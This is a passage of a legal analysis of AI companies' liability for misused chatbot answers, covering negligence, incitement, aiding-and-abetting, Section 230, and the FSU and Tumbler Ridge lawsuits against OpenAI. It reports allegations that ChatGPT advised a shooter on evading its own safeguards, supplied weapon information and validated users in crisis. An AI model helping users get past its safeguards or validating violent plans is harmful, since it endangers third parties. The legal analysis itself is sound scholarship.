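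The court answered only questions of law, so it didn't decide whether Docusearch had been careless or had caused the death. Courts in other states need not follow its decision. A deployer would also point out that it runs a general service, whereas Docusearch's business was finding information about people. That distinction seems weak when the assistant has done the same job as Docusearch, because the court based its reasoning on the danger of the disclosure. Goldberg and Zipursky could accept Docusearch's duty as the kind of new duty courts are free to recognise, although the company had no relationship with Boyer.

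It is less clear what reasonable care would involve. A broker could ask clients who they are and why they want the information. Volokh (2014) warns in *Tort Law vs. Privacy* that duties of reasonable care can push companies to gather sensitive information about people and install comprehensive surveillance, which a government may later be able to use. An AI company that tried to vet everyone who asked for an address would have to do a lot of this data collection and surveillance. It could avoid the problem by refusing to give out any private person's address, because it would then not need to know anything about the user.

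### Incitement and the article about a dangerous practice

Explaining a lock is more like publishing than brokering, and American publishers can rely on the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, which limits awards of damages as well as criminal penalties. The questions that the federal judge sent to New Hampshire did not concern the First Amendment.

The best-known test comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for advocating violence. A state may punish people for advocating crime only if their words are directed at producing imminent lawless action and are likely to produce it. Applying this test in *Hess v. Indiana*, the Court held that the state could not punish an antiwar demonstrator who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later", because he was at worst calling for illegal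 action at some indefinite time. A factual answer from a chatbot would almost never meet this test, because it explains how to do something without urging anyone to do it.

In *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine, Inc.*, Judge Rubin (1987) applied the test to a magazine article about a dangerous sexual practice. A fourteen-year-old boy read the article, tried the practice and died. His mother and the friend who found him sued, and a jury awarded them $182,000 in total. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the verdict. Rubin wrote that no fair reading could make the article advocacy, let alone incitement, and it had warned readers at least ten times that the practice was dangerous.

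Rubin doubted that the incitement test suited the case, because the test grew out of concern about speakers rousing crowds. But he refused to replace it with a looser one. He reasoned that if plaintiffs could win by showing that an article "negligently helped bring about a real injury", articles about crack cocaine or hang-gliding could lead to liability just as easily. He distinguished *Weirum*, the case about the radio station's prize contest, partly because the broadcast was a promotional device and may have had only limited protection.

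*Herceg* is an imperfect precedent for misuse because the reader hurt himself rather than someone else. The trial court had also dismissed the negligence claim before trial, and Judge Edith Jones agreed with the result only because the plaintiffs had not appealed that dismissal.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025), a free-speech group, cites a closer case in a court brief about AI. In *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1981), a girl sued a television network after other children attacked her, allegedly imitating a scene in a film the network had shown. A California court rejected the claim, reasoning that a duty of care would make networks much more reluctant to choose controversial material. The man in the general-answer case would face the same objection, because a company that had to pay damages for every misused explanation would explain much less.

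### The manual for contract killers

In 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Horn's former husband had hired him in order to get the $2 million Trevor had received in settlement for an earlier injury. Perry had bought a manual on contract killing from Paladin Enterprises, a mail-order publisher, and he followed many of its instructions. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

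The trial judge in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* dismissed the case because the manual taught murder without inciting it. Judge Luttig, writing for the Fourth Circuit, reversed that decision in 1997. He read *Brandenburg* as protecting abstract advocacy of crime, which did not include detailed instructions for killing people. Courts had long rejected free-speech defences from people who used words to help others commit crimes, such as speakers who taught audiences how to file false tax returns. Luttig saw no reason to treat a civil claim differently, at least where the publisher had the specific purpose of helping criminals.

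Paladin had already conceded this purpose. To get a ruling on whether the First Amendment was a complete defence, it formally agreed that it had meant to attract and assist criminals, that it had known and intended that they would use the manual to plan and carry out murders, and that it had assisted Perry in particular. An AI company is very unlikely to concede anything like this.

Luttig thought a jury could have found the same intention without these concessions, from four kinds of evidence taken together. The manual openly declared that its purpose was to teach murder, and it encouraged readers to go ahead. Paladin appeared to market it to criminals through its catalogue, which was in practice the only way to buy it, and a jury could conclude that it had no genuine lawful use. A later case supports him. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hit Man Manual*, the victims of an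 attempted contract killing sued Paladin in Oregon in 2001. Paladin made no equivalent stipulations there, but the court still let the claims proceed because of the manual's content and marketing. Paladin's insurer settled both cases, so no jury decided whether Paladin was liable.

*Rice* can therefore apply to a publisher that denies any criminal purpose, but hardly any of the evidence Luttig cited would exist against the maker of a general-purpose assistant. Makers advertise these assistants to everyone, and nearly everyone uses them lawfully. The closest match to Paladin would be someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model and advertises it to criminals. An assistant that urges a user to go through with an attack would resemble Paladin's manual in that respect, but Paladin could read the manual before choosing to sell it, while an AI company usually sees its model's encouragement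 only afterwards, if at all.

Luttig also wrote that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that somebody could misuse information. He was thinking of people who publish or broadcast to large, undifferentiated audiences and could not tolerate being sued under a lower standard. Ordinary negligence depends on foreseeability, so this limit could defeat negligence claims against AI companies over misused answers, even where a court would otherwise recognise a duty.

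### Speech that makes crime easier

Fagan (2000), in the paper *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, proposes making Luttig's tentative limit a firm rule, so that a publisher of a criminal manual is liable only if it actually intended to assist crime. The rule would protect people who write chemistry textbooks and crime novels, who know that some reader may misuse their work but don't want that to happen.

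Volokh had doubts about relying on intention in an earlier article, *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), which covers everything from bomb manuals to websites that name police informers. Two publishers could print the same instructions, one to help criminals and the other to inform the public, and the instructions would be equally dangerous. A jury would have to guess at the publisher's motive, and an innocent publisher might keep quiet rather than risk a wrong guess. He preferred to permit liability in three situations:

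- The speaker tells a few people something, knowing that they are likely to use it for crime.
- The information has virtually no lawful use, even if the speaker publishes it widely.
- The information could help someone cause extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

An explanation of an ordinary lock fits none of these. Disclosing the address may not fit either, because old friends and process servers use addresses lawfully, and the deployer did not know what its user was likely to do. Volokh's approach would therefore protect some disclosures that a New Hampshire court might find careless.

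His distinction between telling a few people and publishing widely is hard to apply to AI. An assistant writes each answer for one user, who may have explained exactly what he wants it for, but the company decides in advance how the assistant should answer millions of people. An answer looks like an accomplice's advice if it is treated as a private reply, but more like a page in an encyclopedia if it is treated as an instance of a general policy. The better comparison probably depends on whether the user revealed anything unusual. The company could refuse a user who announced a crime without refusing anyone else, whereas damages for answering a question that everyone asks in the same way would put pressure on it to stop answering all of them.

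### How much a company must know to aid and abet

*Rice* was a claim for aiding and abetting, and the U.S. Supreme Court has since decided two cases that show how difficult these claims are under federal law. In the first, the family of a man killed by an ISIS member at a nightclub in Turkey sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a statute that makes people liable if they aid and abet international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The Court interpreted aiding and abetting to mean "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrong, according to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The claim failed even though the companies allegedly knew that ISIS supporters were using their platforms to recruit and raise money.

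In the second case, Mexico sued seven American gun companies over weapons that reached its drug cartels. Congress had largely blocked such lawsuits in 2005, but FindLaw (2025) explains that an exception applies if a company knowingly broke a law on gun sales. Mexico therefore argued that the companies had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) unanimously rejected the argument in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*.

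Under federal law, according to Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, a person is an accomplice to a crime only if he takes an active step to further it and intends to make it easier. In Judge Learned Hand's words, he must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". The help usually has to go to a specific crime. Someone can aid a whole category of crimes, but only if the assistance is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Failing to prevent a crime is rarely enough without some independent duty to act. An ordinary merchant does not become an accomplice just by knowing that a fraction of his customers will misuse his goods.

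Kagan contrasted both cases with *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which the Court upheld a mail-order pharmacy's conviction for helping a small-town doctor distribute morphine illegally. The pharmacy sold him at least 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed. It gave him special discounts on his largest orders, used high-pressure sales methods and continued after federal officials warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. Mexico alleged nothing similar. It did not name the rogue dealers or identify particular illegal sales, and the manufacturers sold to independent distributors rather than directly to dealers.

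A company therefore doesn't aid and abet just because it knows that some customers are criminals. Even knowing who they are may not be enough. Kagan wrote that it was "far from clear" that selling to known rogue dealers on the same terms as everyone else could ever count as aiding and abetting. *Direct Sales* was different because the pharmacy also encouraged the doctor to buy more.

A service open to everyone can still meet this standard if it gives special help to a particular criminal. According to the Court, the social media companies had at most "stood back and watched", but an AI assistant writes the user an answer. If a user describes a planned burglary and the assistant suggests how to carry it out, the help is active and goes to a specific crime. However, usually no one at the AI company knows about it, whereas the social media companies allegedly had the knowledge but gave no particular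 help.

When prosecutors cannot prove that a defendant knew the relevant facts, they sometimes prove wilful blindness instead, which the law journal Just Security describes as deliberately avoiding facts that would make one's conduct unlawful. This might cover a company that stopped reviewing flagged conversations so that it could deny knowing about them, but it would not cover an engineer who forgot to turn a filter back on.

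These decisions don't bind a state court applying its own tort law. Luttig assumed that Maryland requires less intent for civil aiding and abetting than for criminal aiding and abetting. He cited Hand's view that, in a civil case, the crime need only be a natural consequence of what the defendant did. A state that applied this literally could hold a company liable without proof that it wanted a crime to happen, and the company would then have to rely on the First Amendment.

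The Supreme Court moved further in defendants' favour in a copyright case in March 2026. Crouch (2026), in *Knowledge Isn't Enough*, reports that the Court reversed a billion-dollar verdict against Cox Communications, an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were infringing copyright. According to Stanford Libraries' *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a provider is liable for users' infringement only if it induced them to infringe or provided a service tailored to infringement. If courts applied that rule to injuries, the provider of a general assistant would rarely be liable, though the provider of a tool built for stalkers could be. However, neither this case nor the two earlier decisions changed the law of negligence. Most of Mexico's claims were for negligence, and they failed because of a statute that protects only the gun industry.

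### Whether a model's answer is speech

All these speech defences assume that the First Amendment covers an AI system's answers. A federal judge in Florida declined to assume this in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims, but in May 2025 the judge allowed most of them to proceed. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". The parties later settled, so no appeal court reviewed her reasoning.

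The judge relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation. Barrett thought the First Amendment protects a platform when its algorithm carries out people's decisions about what to remove. She suggested the answer might be different if the platform lets an AI tool decide what counts as hateful, because it is less clear that a person with First Amendment rights made the decision. On that view, a model's answer may be unprotected because no person chose its words.

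FIRE replies that both developers and users make expressive choices. Developers choose the training material and adjust the model until it answers as they want, and users ask for particular information or ideas. Nobody in the case claimed that the chatbot had rights of its own. FIRE also notes that people have sued AI companies for defamation, which requires a false statement of fact, and asks how an answer could be a statement under defamation law without being speech.

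Its most persuasive argument is that if a model's output were not speech, the government could forbid AI systems to criticise officials or to mention episodes of history that it disliked. People who use these systems to learn about politics would lose something even if no human had chosen the words. Users' rights, on which Character Technologies had relied, are therefore a firmer basis for protection than developers' rights.

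FIRE's argument that a model's output expresses its developers' choices is weaker for answers that someone misuses. A developer shapes its model's general style and caution, but nobody there decided to express one woman's address. Developers also often say that they could not have predicted a harmful answer, which makes it awkward for them to claim that answer as their own expression.

Recognising the output as speech would not necessarily end the case, although FIRE told the court that it might. Everyone in *Rice* agreed that the manual was speech, and Paladin still lost. Treating the output as speech would, however, let an AI company argue for the protection publishers have had against negligence claims. If the output were not speech, a court could treat a harmful answer like any other harmful product feature, without having to ask about incitement or intention.

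### Section 230 and text that nobody else wrote

Online companies have another defence, which they often prefer because it can end a case without an argument about incitement. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". Ryan explains in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet* that Google generally can't be liable for retrieving and displaying harmful content it did not create, and that Facebook can typically avoid liability for what a user posts. According to FIRE, hundreds of courts have followed *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), which applied the protection even to companies that knew about the harmful content.

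Section 230 fits generated text badly because it protects a company only from claims over information provided by "another" content provider. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. When a user asks an AI assistant how a lock works, the user supplies the question and the assistant composes the answer. If the company behind the assistant is even partly responsible for creating that answer, it is a content provider itself, and section 230 does not protect it from claims over the answer.

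Supporters of wider protection can argue that a model only rearranges other people's writing at a user's request. Search engines also use software to select and shorten other people's text, and section 230 protects them. The policy behind section 230 may also apply, since a company that fears a lawsuit over every answer will refuse many harmless questions. The argument is strongest when an assistant finds a web page and quotes it, and weak when the assistant answers from its training, because usually nobody can say whose information it was.

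Courts have started to distinguish between a single platform's different activities when they apply section 230. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports a case in which investors clicked on scammers' advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and bought shares that became nearly worthless. The investors said that Meta's AI had helped generate the advertisements, and the court refused to dismiss their claims on section 230 grounds. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a similar distinction, in which a platform may keep the protection if it uses generative AI to moderate content but may lose it if it uses the AI to enhance or revise content.

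*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024) argues against blanket immunity for AI and finds that section 230 protection depends heavily on how a system works. That seems right, though it gives companies an odd incentive, because an assistant that copies an outdated address word for word from a website would have a better claim to protection than one that checks the address and corrects it.

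If an AI company defends an answer as an expression of its own views, it undermines the claim that somebody else provided the information. It can avoid this contradiction by relying instead on its users' right to receive information.

### The two example cases under these precedents

The woman's best claim in the address case is for negligence against the deployer. In New Hampshire she could argue that its assistant did for her attacker what Docusearch did for Youens, and in other states she could ask the court to adopt the same reasoning. A claim for aiding and abetting would almost certainly fail, because nobody at the deployer knew what the user intended and the disabled filter was an oversight.

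The deployer would argue that the address was true and public, and that foreseeable misuse isn't enough to make anyone liable for speech. The second argument comes from *Rice*, where Luttig was concerned about people who address large audiences. But the assistant told one man where one private woman lived and when she would be home. Awarding damages for that would discourage very little speech that the public needs to hear, so a court could allow her claim without threatening textbooks or newspapers. No appeal court has yet decided this question for an AI system, and a judge who saw the assistant as a kind of publisher might disagree.

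Section 230 would probably protect the deployer if the assistant had only linked to a people-search page, but it is much less likely to cover the combined answer that the assistant wrote.

The developer is less like Docusearch because it supplied the model but did not run the service that disclosed the address. It resembles a company that sells search software to brokers. *Remsburg* does not cover such a company, so the woman would have to argue more generally that training the model to be merely cautious about addresses created an unreasonable risk.

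These precedents don't much help the man in the general-answer case. The explanation of the lock identified no victim and created no special temptation. The company had no criminal purpose and knew only what any merchant knows about his customers. Section 230 might not protect an answer that the assistant composed from its training, but the company probably wouldn't need that protection.

The victim would have a stronger case if the user had typed the victim's address and said that he meant to break in that night. The company could then have refused that user alone, so the main reason for protecting publishers would be much weaker. Aiding and abetting would still be hard to prove unless somebody at the company had seen the message. A negligence claim would be plausible, but the court would have to decide whether the First Amendment requires proof of intent when an AI system answers a user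 who has said he plans to commit a crime, a question none of these cases settles.

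## The shooting lawsuits against OpenAI

Two groups of lawsuits in American federal courts are testing these rules on real conversations. One concerns a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, and the other concerns a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI both developed and deployed the system in these cases, so it has no other company to blame. News reports up to 8 December 2026 mention no ruling in either group on whether OpenAI can be liable, so most of the plaintiffs' account is still allegation.

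### The Florida State University case

In *Joshi v. OpenAI*, filed in May 2026, the widow of a man who died in the FSU shooting is suing the company. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, she alleges that the accused gunman, a student named Ikner, asked ChatGPT when the Student Union was busiest. The attack took place near that building just before lunchtime on a weekday. She argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone that police might need to investigate.

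Ikner faces two charges of first-degree murder and several of attempted murder. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty. No court has yet found that the man who had these conversations was the gunman.

OpenAI accepts that ChatGPT answered questions. In a statement that Brown quotes, its spokesman said the answers were factual, the information was widely available in public sources, and ChatGPT "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". The company has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Reese Gourley, a survivor of the same shooting, sued the company in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

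In April 2026, Florida's attorney general announced a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT had offered Ikner advice. Any charge would have to be against OpenAI or someone who works there. Complicity ordinarily requires an intention to help, and the public allegations don't suggest that anyone at OpenAI had that intention.

Florida also has a civil case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A federal judge sent it back to state court, Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. That ruling did not decide who is right. Eight other state attorneys general sued in October, alleging that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). A state that accuses a company of misleading consumers doesn't ordinarily have to prove that a particular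 answer led to a particular shooting, so these cases may avoid the hardest parts of a victim's claim.

### The Tumbler Ridge cases

In June 2025 OpenAI's safety system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar for conversations involving gun violence. The company banned the account and did not tell the police. She then opened a second account. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed two members of her family at home and six people at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then killed herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) puts the number of injured at 27.

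OpenAI admits that it banned the account and did not report it. After the shooting, Altman wrote in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. His apology is not an admission that the law required a report, since people can regret an omission that broke no rule.

The main factual dispute is over what OpenAI's reviewers thought. According to the plaintiffs, two employees who looked at the account thought there was a real danger that Van Rootselaar would seriously injure someone, and advised telling the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI has said it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying police. Both statements could be true. British Columbia alleges that the review team recommended a report and the company's leadership refused, and that refusal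 could also be described as a decision that the threshold was not met.

Victims first sued OpenAI in April 2026. Witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more lawsuits at the start of September, after OpenAI withdrew from mediation, according to British Columbia's premier in The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province announced its own case on 21 September. By November there were 41 lawsuits, all in federal court in California, and the plaintiffs included the local school district.

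OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits on two grounds. In mid-September it argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, and on 18 November it argued that they would fail in any court. Some reports date the November motion to 7 December, apparently because a less redacted version became public that day. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), reports that OpenAI had filed it weeks earlier.

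On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the quoted conversations entirely sealed, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). She allowed the parties to black out references to other people and specific guidance on making weapons. The complete chat logs remain under seal while the two sides negotiate, so outsiders have only the passages that each side has chosen to describe.

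### The claim that ChatGPT supplied useful information

The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of supplying useful information, of encouraging the user or failing to challenge them, and of failing to warn anyone when it knew enough to do so. The shooter's own decision to shoot is a different kind of obstacle to each accusation.

For the information claim, OpenAI can't easily use the shooter's choice as an excuse if an answer was careless because of the risk that someone would use it in an attack. The main dispute is therefore whether a reasonable company would have given the same answer.

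The reported question about the Student Union is a weak basis for this claim. Anyone meeting a friend for lunch might ask it. Ikner was also a student there and could see when the building was crowded, so the answer may have told him little. OpenAI's defence that the facts were public is strong here, both on whether the answer was careless and whether it made a difference.

Joshi has a better argument if she relies on the whole conversation. The accused allegedly asked about suicide, assassination attempts on the president and what would follow a mass shooting at the university. Brown points out that each question has an innocent explanation. For instance, most people who contemplate suicide never shoot anyone, and a student who is afraid of school shootings might well ask about the aftermath of one.

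This argument is persuasive about each question alone, but the relevant risk is that posed by people who ask all of them and also write whatever else this user wrote. That risk could be far higher than the risk from any one question. Only OpenAI could estimate it, by checking its records for similar conversations. The published accounts of the case don't include such an estimate.

The most damaging report in the Tumbler Ridge cases is that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its own safeguards to obtain information about violent scenarios. The magazine Mother Jones published it in September, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. IT之家 says the magazine also reported that ChatGPT told her how to make a weapon. If the plaintiffs can prove that ChatGPT gave the advice on safeguards, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that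 she defeated reasonable precautions, because its own product helped her do it. Such advice is also harder to defend than an explanation of locks, because it has fewer innocent uses.

OpenAI says the plaintiffs have quoted her conversations selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

These totals help OpenAI show that it took some care, but the reports don't include how many requests ChatGPT answered, and a single harmful answer could matter even after 1,800 refusals. The totals may also help the plaintiffs, because 1,800 refusals gave the company many reasons to look at the user's account, and 500 recommendations of professional help suggest that ChatGPT was detecting distress. Some of the refusals may have been mistaken, or have come in bursts as she reworded one request, so a court would need to see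 the conversations before treating the number of refusals as a measure of danger.

The plaintiffs say that updates in the autumn of 2025, months before the attack, made it easier for the shooter to get violent content from ChatGPT. OpenAI replies that after a run of cautious responses she complained about the new version and said she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If so, a later answer from ChatGPT is less likely to have made the difference, and a jury would want to know what the other model told her. But her remaining use could still include an important answer, and a fall in use during the autumn has no bearing on whether OpenAI should have called the police in June.

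### The claim that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter

If ChatGPT encouraged an attack, the shooter's decision is less independent of it than if ChatGPT had only supplied facts, because urging an attack is an attempt to influence that decision. This helps plaintiffs answer the argument that the shooter's intervening crime relieves OpenAI of responsibility. Similarly, the radio station in *Weirum* had a harder time blaming the teenagers who raced for a prize because it had run the contest.

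Causation is difficult to prove. A plaintiff can sometimes trace a piece of information to an attack because the attacker did what the answer described, but encouragement can't be traced that way. The judge in the English prosecution of Jaswant Singh Chail did find that a chatbot's approval was part of the reason for his crime. Most juries, though, would have to infer a person's motives from messages, and Van Rootselaar is dead and can't be questioned.

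Failing to challenge a user is an even weaker basis for liability, because an assistant that stays neutral has not added to the danger. British Columbia's complaint, as quoted by Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, tries to address this by alleging a "documented history" of ChatGPT continuing to "mirror and validate users in crisis". Validation falls between silence and urging, because a reply that treats a violent fantasy as reasonable may strengthen it without recommending anything.

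The 500 recommendations of professional help are more direct evidence against this claim than the 1,800 refusals. An assistant that repeatedly tells a user to get help is not obviously endorsing her plans. But it might have done both in different conversations, and one can't tell from the average tone of a long record whether a few replies went badly wrong.

The victims and their families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter. Human reviewers had read some of her messages, so this claim doesn't depend on arguing that the company knew what a message said because it had stored it. But the reviewers had read about violent scenarios, which falls short of knowing about a planned attack on a school, and the company responded by banning her. It is hard to call that conscious participation in the shooting eight months later.

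### The free-speech defence

OpenAI and Altman argue that the First Amendment protects conversations with AI chatbots just as it protects books and video games. The comparison with games helps them more, because the Supreme Court held in 2011 that games are protected speech even though players take part in the story, so interaction alone doesn't remove the protection. The plaintiffs can respond that a game's designers write its dialogue in advance, whereas nobody at OpenAI wrote ChatGPT's replies.

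Joshi has told the Florida court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. She can cite the Florida ruling against Character Technologies, but it is not binding on her court. The judge in that case sits in the Middle District of Florida, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) notes, and Joshi sued in the Northern District.

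The plaintiffs have to overcome both free speech protection and the shooter's intervening crime, and facts that help with one make the other harder. If the AI system encouraged the shooter, the shooter's choice is less of an obstacle to liability, but general encouragement of violence is close to the advocacy that *Brandenburg* protects. Detailed instructions get less constitutional protection after *Rice*, at least where the supplier meant to help criminals, but they leave the decision to commit the crime entirely to the user.

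Neither difficulty much affects the warning claim, which alleges that OpenAI should have told the police what it had seen. A court could require such a report without restricting what ChatGPT says to its users.

### The claim that OpenAI should have warned someone

Most of the Tumbler Ridge litigation is about this claim. A duty to protect people from a dangerous person exists because that person may commit a crime, so the crime can hardly excuse a failure to protect them. OpenAI's main defense is therefore that it had no such duty.

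The plaintiffs have several ways to argue for a duty. One is to rely on what ChatGPT itself did, because the rule that no one has to protect strangers doesn't cover a company that has added to the danger. If a jury believed the reports about advice on evading safeguards, the ordinary duty of care could apply, and reasonable care might include calling the police. The totals of refusals and recommendations also matter here, because they support OpenAI's picture of itself as a bystander that saw something worrying.

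British Columbia also stresses that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and set up a team to review dangerous accounts. The province could argue that the company voluntarily took on the task of protecting the public and did it badly. Courts usually require more, such as proof that the effort increased the danger or that somebody relied on it. People in Tumbler Ridge presumably did not know that OpenAI was reviewing anyone's account, so reliance would be hard to show.

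The plaintiffs would then have to prove that a warning would have prevented the attack. British Columbia's complaint alleges that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) "could have prevented the tragedy". The usual standard is stricter. On the arithmetic set out earlier, they would have to show that the call would have cut the chance of the attack by more than half. Whether it would have done so depends on what the police already knew about her, what powers they had, whether she could get a gun, and whether police attention would have lasted from June to February.

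The published allegations in Joshi's case don't include a claim that any employee read the conversations before the shooting. Her argument that ChatGPT should have alerted someone is therefore about its design. She must persuade a court that a reasonable company would have built a system to recognise this conversation as dangerous and pass it to a person. OpenAI's reply that it could not have known the plan is much stronger in her case than in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where employees had read enough to ban the account.

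### The therapist's duty to protect

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, told the court in October that OpenAI's position resembled a therapist's. He relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the 1976 decision on therapists whose patients threaten someone.

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, and they held him briefly but let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

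The California Supreme Court allowed Tarasoff's parents to sue. It held that if a therapist concludes, or should have concluded by professional standards, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or telling the police. The therapist's relationship with the patient was enough to create this duty, even though he had no relationship with Tarasoff.

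Tarasoff helps the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs in several ways. A user may confide in ChatGPT for months, and Stacey argues that it played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI had no relationship with the victims, but Poddar's psychologist had none with Tatiana Tarasoff either. The plaintiffs also allege that two reviewers noticed the danger and recommended a report, so they don't need a court to decide what an ideal reviewer would have noticed.

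OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. That is true, and it may be enough if the judge reads *Tarasoff* as a rule for one profession. It is a weaker answer to the court's reasoning in that case. The court relied on therapists' training in judging danger, which OpenAI's reviewers may not have had. But the company set a threshold for calling the police and employed people to apply it, so it can't easily say that judging threats is no part of its work.

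A bigger difference is that a therapist has met the patient, usually knows a good deal about his life, and can ask what he meant. A reviewer at OpenAI sees text from a stranger who may be writing a story, playing a game or testing the system.

*Tarasoff* also has limits that may matter more than the licence. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a boy who had said he would kill some young child in the neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn because he had not threatened anyone identifiable. The state legislature later limited therapists' liability similarly. OpenAI likewise describes the therapist's duty as covering threats against "a readily identifiable person". Reports of the June 2025 conversations describe scenarios of gun violence but do not say whether Van Rootselaar named a target.

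The requirement of a named victim makes sense for warnings to victims, because nobody can warn a person they can't identify. It makes less sense for reports to the police, who can visit the person making the threat. In a case like this, the company would usually know more about the account holder than about any victim. A court extending *Tarasoff* to AI companies could reasonably require them to report threats to the police even when no victim is named, but it would be making new law.

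The facts of *Tarasoff* also contain a warning for British Columbia. The psychologist did call the police, and the call didn't save her.

### What it would cost to report users

A therapist might have a few dozen patients, but a popular assistant has hundreds of millions of users. Even a company with a careful policy would therefore report many harmless people to the police.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 million people use an assistant and 50 of them will attack someone this year. An automatic filter flags 40 of those 50, but also one in every thousand of the other users, or about 500,000 innocent people. If the company reports everyone the filter flags and the police can stop a quarter of the attacks reported to them, reporting prevents ten attacks, and the company reports 50,000 innocent people for each attack prevented.

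Now suppose that employees read the flagged conversations first and report 32 of the 40 attackers and 1% of the innocent people to the police. The police stop eight attacks but also receive the names of about 5,000 innocent people, or 625 for each attack prevented. Human review prevents slightly fewer attacks but cuts the number of innocent people reported per attack prevented by a factor of 80.

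Whether 625 is too many depends on what happens to those people. A conversation with a local officer is a small burden if it prevents a school shooting. But an armed visit to someone in a mental health crisis can end in a death, and in some countries a report could expose a person to persecution. The review also invades privacy, since employees would have read the conversations of half a million people who had no violent plans.

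People would also change what they say. Justice Clark, dissenting in *Tarasoff*, argued that patients who feared disclosure would avoid treatment or hold back, and that violence might increase as a result. Similarly, a user who expects to be reported may never write the message that would have led ChatGPT to suggest professional help. She may also move to a service that reports nobody, or download a model to run herself. OpenAI's account of Van Rootselaar's departure suggests that refusals alone can lead a user to leave.

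These objections are strong against a duty to report every flagged account, but much weaker against a duty to report only when a trained reviewer has read the conversation and judged the threat of serious violence credible. By then the company has already invaded the user's privacy to some extent, and a report gives the police one more person to look into. If the plaintiffs are right about the two reviewers, OpenAI would have broken even this narrow duty.

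A narrow duty would encourage companies to employ no reviewers, since they could avoid the duty that way. Courts could address this by also asking whether the review system was reasonable, although that would bring back some of the pressure to read more conversations. Another precaution, which would involve the police less, is for companies to try harder to keep people banned for violent content from opening second accounts. The drawback is that reliable checks would require people to identify themselves when they sign up, but this would not put thousands of names in police files.

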